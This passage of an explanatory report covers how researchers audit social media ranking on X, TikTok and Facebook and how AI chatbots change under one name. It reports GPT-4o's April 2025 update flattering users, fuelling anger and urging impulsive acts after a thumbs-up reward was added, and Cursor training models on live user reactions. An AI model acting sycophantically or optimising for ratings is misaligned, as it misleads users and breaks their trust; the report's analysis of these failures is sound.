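The last column allows for the general rise by dividing the growth in Musk's views (to 2.38 times their earlier level) by the growth in the others' (to 1.57 times), which gives about 1.52. Graham and Andrejevic also found that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility after July than left-leaning ones. They suspect that X adjusted its algorithm, and they cite reports that Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts in 2023, but they say that nobody can be sure without access to X's internal workings. X did not reply to a request for comment.

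The main difficulty is that 13 July was also the day of an assassination attempt on Trump. Interest in politics would have surged in any case, and Musk had just become one of Trump's most prominent supporters. A statistical test can find the date a series changed, but it can't separate the effects of two events on that date. Joe Biden left the race on 21 July, which changed the audience for Kamala Harris, whose account was in the comparison.

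Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a blog commentary, raises other problems with the study. The study was a working paper that no journal had reviewed, and it examined only ten accounts. The Democratic accounts belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr., so the two groups may have attracted attention for different reasons. X had published some of its ranking code, which might have helped, but it had not updated the public copy since July 2023 when the commentary appeared.

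Graham repeated the figures in 2026 as further evidence of bias, alongside the experiments on X's feed. Those experiments make it more plausible that X's ranking favours the right, but they don't show that it changed in July 2024. Gauthier and colleagues finished theirs almost a year before the endorsement. A standing panel of sock puppets that did not follow Musk could have provided better evidence. If his posts had suddenly appeared more often in their feeds than equally popular posts by others, the surge in public interest would have been a less likely explanation.

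### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce three earlier audits of TikTok. They relied mainly on a 2022 study by Boeker and Urman, which tested how location, watching, liking and following influence the For You feed. They collected their data in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the original.

For each test, the team ran two new accounts at the same time, so news events and new uploads affected both alike. Usually, a control account scrolled through the feed and watched every video to the end, while the second account did the same with one difference. In one test it liked any video with a hashtag on a list of interests such as food, gaming and pets. In another it followed ten random creators. In others it appeared to be in Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine instead of the United States. To test watch time, the researchers had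 the second account watch selected videos for longer, up to four times their length. Each account went through four sessions of 250 videos, with about a day between sessions so that TikTok could adapt.

The team also ran two identical accounts to see how much their feeds would diverge by chance. The average similarity of their hashtags was only 10%, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's study. Any effect of liking or following had to be distinguished from this chance variation.

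#### What had changed

Boeker and Urman found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. In 2025, watching was the strongest signal, ahead of following, and liking had a clear effect only when the account liked videos on consistent topics. The earlier study also found that watching more than 75% of a video added little, whereas in 2025 watching it four times had a strong effect. If the 2025 result is right, watching alone can narrow a user's feed.

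The evidence for this order is weaker than it sounds. It rests partly on a measure that treats two videos as similar if any hashtag on one matches or is part of a hashtag on the other. By this measure, longer watching reduced the similarity between the control feed and the other feed by about 2% when the bot chose videos at random and about 1% when it followed a list of interests. Liking videos at random increased the similarity by 9%. The team ran most tests only once, but repeated four and found no significant differences.

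#### Results that depended on the measure

Average play counts gave a different result. TikTok tends to show less popular, more specialised videos as it learns a user's tastes, so a falling average should indicate personalisation. But when the bot watched random videos for longer, the average fell by only 2% for that account and by 38% for its control. On this measure, the extra watching seemed to make the feed less personal. When the bot chose videos by interest, the fall was similar for both accounts, at 70% and 64%. The team suspects that this may be because its list of interests was very general, and popular topics have popular videos.

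Location also appeared to have a large effect on feeds by one measure and a modest effect by another. The stricter measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of hashtags two videos share by the number of different hashtags they have between them. Two videos that share 2 hashtags out of 10 are 20% similar by this measure but 100% similar by the looser one. By the strict measure, feeds in other countries were mostly about a tenth as similar to the American controls as the controls were to one another. By the loose measure, they were around 65% similar to the controls, compared with 80 to 90% among the controls.

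#### The missing likes and follows

After the audit, the researchers used European data protection law to request the data that TikTok held on their bots. The watch histories matched the bots' actions almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for accounts that people operated through the TikTok website, while actions in the mobile app appeared normally. The ranking system may therefore never have received many of the bots' likes and follows.

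This makes it hard to interpret the main finding. TikTok may have made watching more important since the earlier study, or following may matter as much as before, but only when a user does it in the app. Boeker and Urman's method may also have contributed, since Mosnar and colleagues note that some earlier audits had bots spend less time on videos they were meant to be interested in than on other videos. Combining the two methods helped because each revealed something the other could not, and only the donated-data check exposed the missing follows.

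#### What the repetition cost

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months repeating earlier studies that used bots to test TikTok. The code for one study lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for another no longer worked. TikTok's web pages changed several times during the project and differed between countries, so the bots' software needed constant repair. About one video in four was an advertisement and one in twenty was a livestream, far more than the earlier teams had encountered. One original test had bots look for videos about a sports event held in the year of that study, and few such videos would have appeared in 2025.

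Most of these obstacles would return with every repetition, which helps explain why researchers usually run an audit only once. The same Slovak institute produced both this study and the 2021 repeat of the YouTube audit. The team has published its code and data, so the next group can at least recalculate the 2025 results with its own measures before concluding that TikTok has changed.

### Bans and legal threats

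Sock puppets generally break a platform's terms of service, and platforms have also objected to some collection tools. In October 2020 Facebook sent a legal demand to New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021.

Mosnar and colleagues argue that the European Union's Digital Services Act allowed them to breach TikTok's terms because they were studying risks that the law covers. TikTok still banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. The researchers think a faulty proxy service may have made the bots look suspicious by placing some of them in the wrong country. The audit could not run in Italy because TikTok banned the bots too quickly.

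## What did cooperation and legal access add?

Only the platform can change the ranking or count what every user saw. Outside researchers can get that kind of access if the company agrees or a law requires it. Meta agreed in 2020 for a set of experiments on the US presidential election. The European Union legislated for access in its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022.

### The 2020 election experiments

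Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side of the partnership and chose 15 other researchers to join them. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the company did not pay the academics, who were fully independent. Michael Wagner, a professor assigned to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and transparent. But he said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

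*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. In August 2020, Facebook and Instagram put survey invitations at the top of American adults' feeds. The researchers randomly assigned people who accepted to either keep the ranked feed or get a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December. Participants also answered up to five surveys and shared their activity on the platform.

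The chronological group spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources (accounts with at least two misinformation reports against them) was more than two-thirds higher than in the ranked feed. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

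Two companion experiments also found no measurable change in political attitudes. One removed reshares, which left people knowing less about the news, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

Ranking could still have a political effect despite these results. The experiments lasted only three months, and people with chronological feeds still read posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked. The participants were also unusual. In the reshare experiment, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation took part, and the comparison group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the United States.

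Most participants had presumably used the ranked feed long before the study began. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that studies like this could not show whether that exposure had already shaped their views. The later experiment on X likewise found no significant effect of switching ranking off.

### The feed that changed during the study

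Meta changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. Around the start of November 2020, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures, but warned that another ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a reply published by *Science* in September 2024, that readers might therefore attribute the effects of an emergency version to Facebook's ordinary ranking.

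They tested this with a separate Meta dataset that counts views of widely shared links. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of how factual their reporting is. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower. Ratings from another organisation, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 such posts for every 100. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, ordinary ranking would have shown about 78 (59.1 / 0.76), a gap of 22%. But the measures could have affected only about the last 51 of the 91 days. Allowing for that, ordinary ranking would have shown about 68, a gap of 32%.

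On either assumption, the ranked feed showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, so the correction weakens the finding but doesn't reverse it. However, the calculation treats two definitions of "untrustworthy" as interchangeable, and the 24% comes from a comparison over time. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation could also have affected that figure.

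The emergency feed wasn't stable either. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of the 63 measures, using a leaked memo that he helped to write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One measure demoted posts in proportion to the software's estimate of the probability that they contained hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely to break the rules would lose 60% of its distribution. Facebook dropped this measure in early December and brought it back after 6 January. On 30 November it had dropped another measure, which targeted posts containing keywords about voter fraud.

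Both withdrawals came before the experiment ended, so the comparison group had at least three versions of the feed in three months, and the published result is an average over them. Facebook did not fully restore the old feed afterwards. It kept demoting videos from publishers it rated poorly and, as far as is publicly known, still leaves groups less than 21 days old out of its recommendations.

Guess and colleagues replied that their results applied to the ranking Facebook used at the time and that their overall conclusions stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta told Holden Thorp, editor in chief of *Science*, that it had been open about the measures. Wagner told him that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Thorp published an editorial to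 alert readers but said no correction was needed, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Guess and colleagues are right about the comparison they made, because users were randomly assigned to feeds and the chronological group saw more untrustworthy content. But their reply does not support the broader claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

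Bagchi and colleagues also identify an imbalance in the rules. The researchers had preregistered their study, declaring its design in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues raise the possibility that a company that knew it was under study could improve its ranking algorithm only until the researchers had finished. In 2020, though, Meta had an obvious other reason to act.

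### Results that no one can repeat

The partnership is still producing papers. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation among all active American adults on the two platforms. According to a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu (*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, UTS, 2026), such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%, it made up about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

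These figures cover 231 million Facebook accounts, so no browser panel could have produced them. They also provide information that an average prevalence figure would not show.

For three months around the election, the researchers removed most posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes on each platform changed measurably, including belief in false claims. The change was small for a typical Facebook user, about three of the 250 posts seen each day. The researchers also found no effect among the heaviest consumers, but those estimates were less precise.

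Rizoiu points out that the comparison group also had the emergency measures, so the experiment tested extra filtering on a feed that Meta had already filtered. Sources counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged them twice, and those partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software then applied their verdicts to many more posts, and anything it missed counted as trustworthy.

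Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues accept that the intervention they tested is no longer possible there. Their paper appeared nearly six years after the experiment. Researchers can reanalyse the data but can't find out whether the result still holds, because the platform no longer produces the labels the experiment depended on. Meta also didn't set up a similar partnership for the 2024 election. US Senator Ed Markey called this disappointing in a letter to the company.

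### When the supplied data was wrong

The dataset of shared links that Bagchi and colleagues used had contained a serious error. Facebook supplied the dataset through Social Science One, a research consortium, and two studies of the 2018 ranking change also relied on it. It covers only links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times.

In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the data Facebook had given researchers did not match the "Widely Viewed Content Report" the company had published in August, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). On 10 September Facebook announced that the American data left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its American users. It blamed a technical error and apologised. Researchers had used the data for two years before anyone found the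 problem, according to Andrew Feinberg of The Independent.

In *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran a study they had published weeks before the announcement. With the corrected data, the estimated share of Facebook clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%, because the missing users had clicked on fake news less often than those included.

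Even the corrected figure was too high. A representative panel run by the research firm Nielsen put the share at 2.5%. Fake news links are more likely than others to be shared publicly, so a dataset limited to links with at least 100 public shares overrepresents them. When Allen and colleagues applied the same cut-off to the panel's data, its figure also rose to 7%.

The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was probably not a deliberate attempt to mislead. Giglietto could detect it only because Facebook had published a second set of figures. If he had not found the mismatch, every study based on the data would have kept the same bias, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. According to Bagchi and colleagues, as of September 2024 Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022.

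### The closure of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle let people follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how many reactions, comments and shares each received. Meta bought it in 2016 and made it free. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, used it with Giglietto's help to publish a daily list of the links with the most engagement on Facebook. Partisan outlets and right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook executives, according to CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024).

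Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US election. More than 170 people and organisations had asked the company to keep it running until January. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) describes how widely researchers, watchdogs and journalists used it.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that CrowdTangle gave a distorted picture because it counted engagement but not how many people saw a post. The criticism is fair, since a post with 1,000 angry comments may have reached fewer people than one with 50. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, shows views and covers comments and short videos.

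However, the replacement was worse than CrowdTangle for studying change. CJR and its partners found that researchers could not use it to track a post's performance over time or follow a custom list of accounts, both of which CrowdTangle had allowed. Giglietto's project had used CrowdTangle to look for coordinated link sharing and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. The new library did not permit that kind of automatic export.

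Access also became much narrower. Tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, but only "several hundred" researchers had reportedly been admitted to the library, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*. Most journalists could not apply.

*Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that collected Facebook data continuously from early 2022 until the day Meta closed CrowdTangle. The researchers could not connect the Content Library to their own software because Meta makes researchers work inside a secure environment. They used a scraper, a program that copies what a site displays, to replace their source of Instagram data, but Facebook was technically harder to scrape. A later change in Facebook's ranking would therefore have fallen in a gap in their data.

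Meta said new data-sharing rules were one reason for closing CrowdTangle, and that it had designed the Meta Content Library to help meet them. Yet *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle* (2024), a newsletter from the advocacy group CAAD, reports that CrowdTangle had inspired the relevant part of the DSA, which some people called "the Crowdtangle provision". The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly because it saw no adequate replacement for the tool.

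### Auditors and the DSA

The DSA puts its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, public health, minors and other public interests. They must also explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and let users change them or opt out of personalisation based on profiling. Independent auditors check compliance every year and report to the European Commission.

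According to Meßmer and Degeling, the transparency, reporting and audit duties start before a platform launches a new product and continue regularly afterwards. A duty tied to launches could have covered Facebook's 2018 change if regulators had treated it as a new product. It would work poorly for continuous retraining, which has no launch, or for hundreds of small changes that each look too minor to examine.

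Meßmer and Degeling also warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use weak audits to make their practices look legitimate. The EU later adopted detailed rules for auditors, but their only requirement for evidence is that it be relevant, sufficient and reliable.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four of the first audit reports, which appeared in late 2024 and covered August 2023 to June 2024. Two accounting firms did the audits: EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms had to judge whether recommender controls really let users influence what they were shown.

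| Platform | Auditor | How the auditor tested the controls | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Positive |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Checked that users could easily find and change the setting | Positive |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence on all the changes made during the period | Negative |

A setting that had no effect on the feed would pass the test on Facebook and Instagram. EY's reports on the two platforms were also nearly identical, although the platforms have different users and patterns of use. The YouTube test was better because it looked at the recommendations themselves, but the report did not say how much they changed. KPMG was the only auditor to openly address the system's continued changes, and TikTok was the only platform to receive a negative conclusion. If that pattern continues,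 platforms will benefit more from auditors who ignore changes in the system than from auditors who admit that these changes are a problem.

Solarova and colleagues trace the weakness to the international standard that the auditors followed, which comes from financial auditing. Its methods include inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure at a particular moment. These methods suit financial controls, because a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless someone changes it. But a setting that reduces profiling today could stop doing so after the model retrains on new signals, even if nobody changes the setting.

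Auditors can't safely rely on a platform's own explanations for its recommendations. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

They read only the public versions of the reports, so they may have missed more thorough tests described in the confidential annexes. They also work at the Slovak institute that ran the repeated bot audits of YouTube and TikTok, and they recommend that method as the remedy, although the TikTok audits proved costly and hard to interpret. A regulator could reduce the cost by requiring platforms to let such bots run undisturbed.

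### What researchers can retrieve

Article 40(12) of the DSA requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to publicly accessible data. Most do so through a research API, which lets a program request posts and their details. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how well these APIs reproduce what users see.

Researchers ran two sock-puppet accounts that mostly engaged with political content. One recorded Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the US election campaign, and the other recorded TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, before the German election. The accounts collected more than 4,000 posts. Between March and June 2025, the researchers searched for the same posts through the Meta Content Library and TikTok's research API.

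Up to about half of the posts were missing. Some may have been deleted in the meantime, but Bekavac and Mayer attribute the losses mainly to limits set by the platforms. Each post also came with less information. For one Instagram post, the site sent 236 fields of data to the user's browser, while the library's API offered 100 and its web interface 14.

Meta's library also uses its own identifiers for posts and accounts, so a researcher can't look up a post by its web address. Bekavac and Mayer had to match Instagram posts through bulk searches and then check the uncertain matches by hand. This makes it hard to combine a record of what a feed displayed with the platform's count of how many people saw each post, the two kinds of evidence outsiders most need.

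Researchers interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) had similar complaints. One compared a politician's TikTok posts in the API with those in the app and found the API results inaccurate. He felt that the platforms were trying to "check the box". Meta also let researchers download content only from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers and profiles with at least 25,000. In a small country, those thresholds could exclude many local politicians.

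The access tools also change. Meta and TikTok have revised what they count as publicly accessible several times since Bekavac and Mayer collected their data. A rise in the number of posts on a topic may therefore occur only because the company has widened the range of accounts in the tool. Both companies publish changelogs for their research tools, which help researchers check this. Neither is obliged to register changes to its ranking in the same way.

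The Commission has begun to enforce the access rule. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the Commission fined X €120 million for giving researchers insufficient access. It also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached Article 40(12), citing burdensome procedures and incomplete or unreliable data. Researchers have reported unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, and some platforms ask to see drafts before publication.

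### Following a change or photographing a moment

Facebook's demotions failed from October 2021 to March 2022, and the public learned of this only from a leaked report. The failure is a good test of these tools.

| Tool | What it would probably have shown | When |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment run with the platform | More untrustworthy posts in the comparison feed, if an experiment had been running | After publication, which took years |
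| Shared-links dataset | A rise in the share of views going to unreliable outlets | After the next data release |
| CrowdTangle | More reactions to pages known for misinformation | Within days |
| Yearly audit | A demotion policy that existed on paper | Up to a year or more later |
| Research API | More views for some of the affected posts | Within weeks, if the tool included them |

CrowdTangle was the fastest of these but gave the weakest evidence of a cause, because reactions to misinformation also rise when there is more of it. An experiment inside the platform gives the strongest evidence, but the 2020 experiments covered only three months. A yearly audit that inspected policies could have missed the failure, even if it took place while the failure was happening.

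A standing holdout whose results the platform published every month would combine the strengths of these tools, but the DSA duties described here do not require one. Bagchi and colleagues ask only for consistent public disclosure of major changes to the algorithms. With such disclosure, readers in 2023 would have known which feed Guess and colleagues had studied. It would not have covered the demotion failure, because Facebook's own engineers did not know what had caused it.

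## How do language models change between named versions?

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on several things besides the model, and its operator can change any of them without changing the name.

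| What can change | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI trains GPT-4o further, using users' ratings |
| System prompt | Anthropic tells Claude Code to keep its answers short |
| Default reasoning effort | Anthropic lowers the setting from high to medium |
| Memory | ChatGPT draws on a user's earlier chats |
| Surrounding software | A bug deletes the model's earlier reasoning |
| Serving hardware and software | A provider moves the model to different chips |

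Users of a language model see only the result of a change, as they do with a feed, where retraining, a new formula, a new rule or new posts can all reorder the same list. But a language model's weights usually change less often than a feed's. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal cycle, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new copy, tests it and then releases it. Until that release, the model in use does not learn from its users.

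A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator puts ahead of the user's message. The operator can change it without training the model, and the change can affect every conversation at once. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a system prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The company published its prompts so that users could check them, but the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line appeared in none of the published versions. xAI updated the public copy by hand, so the omission may have been careless.

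Memory is a store of notes about a user that the software adds to the text the model reads. It doesn't change the model's weights, so mistakes are easier to undo. An operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Because of memory, two people using the same model on the same day may get quite different answers.

The hardware matters because computers store numbers with limited precision. If a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The effect is larger in models that send each token to only a few of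 their many parts, for example 8 out of 384, because a tiny rounding difference can activate a different part. Dzhulgakov says such differences usually average out in ordinary use and leave benchmark scores unchanged.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users excessively. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

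OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Staff choose the weight of each signal, much as a platform's staff choose the weights in a value formula.

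The April update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT answers. It also included changes intended to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer an advantage of 0.20 over a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.08. Any one change would leave the frank answer ahead by 0.12, but all three together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, and training would begin to push the model towards flattery. These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI has not published the real weights.

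#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but its evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and its other automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and general chat performance. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the pre-launch checks.

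OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. In such tests the company looks at thumbs ratings, usage and which of two answers people prefer. OpenAI had trained the new model partly to earn better thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that it had improved. Facebook created a similar problem when it judged a correction to its MSI ranking by the effect on MSI.

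The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to choose between these impressions and favourable metrics, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

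#### The rollback

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change could serve as a stopgap because it required no retraining, but the fault was in the weights, so OpenAI had to replace them to remove it.

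OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to announce even subtle updates. Its explanation of the cause is plausible, but neither post reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

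### Claude Code's apparent decline

Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that uses the company's Claude models to write and edit software. In March and April 2026, a growing number of users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Anthropic found no fault in the models or in the API through which other companies' programs use them.

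| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

#### Less reasoning by default

Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic set it to high when it introduced Opus 4.6 in February, but some users waited so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product.

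Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. The company reversed the decision after 34 days. The trade-off was deliberate and announced, and Anthropic's tests had correctly predicted its direction but could not measure how much customers would mind.

#### The reasoning that disappeared

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model can use its reasons for earlier edits at each step. Anthropic also caches recently used text, which makes it cheaper to process again. After a long pause the text drops out of the cache, and Anthropic planned to save money by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

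A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn in the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices, and it became repetitive and sometimes used tools oddly. The deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code passed human and automated review, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so tests of a fresh session would miss it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code along with the surrounding code,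 Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

#### The word limit

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

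While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Its earlier tests had been too narrow to detect the drop.

#### Why the complaints were hard to read

These faults affected different users at different times. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle for an hour would have seen none of them before 16 April. Someone on the default setting who often took long breaks would have had two at once from 26 March to 7 April. Up-to-date copies of the program had none of the faults between 10 and 16 April. Across all users, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

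Willison (2026) concluded that the many complaints were "grounded in real problems" even though the models were not to blame. By Anthropic's account, a researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API during those weeks would have found nothing wrong with it.

Users have not always received such an explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that people accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and that OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release. It also attributes earlier complaints about Claude to bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure, and argues that apparent declines in a model often come from the software around it. That fits the Claude Code problems, but GPT-4o's sycophancy came from its training.

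Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to release riskier changes gradually. The first measure addresses the cause of much of the delay, which was that employees using a different version could not see what customers saw.

### Composer and learning from live users

Staff decided on each of the GPT-4o and Claude Code changes separately. Cursor, which makes a code editor, instead updates some of its models' weights throughout the day based on its users' reactions. This is the closest match to a platform's continuously retrained feed.

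Cursor first did this with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. A suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, one that the user rejects earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

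0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when users are at least 25% likely to accept it. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

Cursor's training method needs data from the current model, so the company has to release each new set of weights to users before it can calculate the next one. In September 2025, each round of this took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the gain came mostly from making fewer unwanted ones.

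Composer is a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor updates it as often as every five hours. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Users work with the current model and produce billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor converts their reactions into reward signals.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
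4. Cursor checks the new model for significant losses on its own sets of tests.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle begins again.

Up to four new models can reach users in a day with no change of name. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, updating the model this way made its edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the length of the tests, the number of users or the uncertainty of the results. Faster answers might explain some of the fall in dissatisfied messages. But code that stays in a project is better evidence of usefulness than a thumbs-up, because keeping bad code causes problems for the programmer.

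#### Two ways to avoid a bad score

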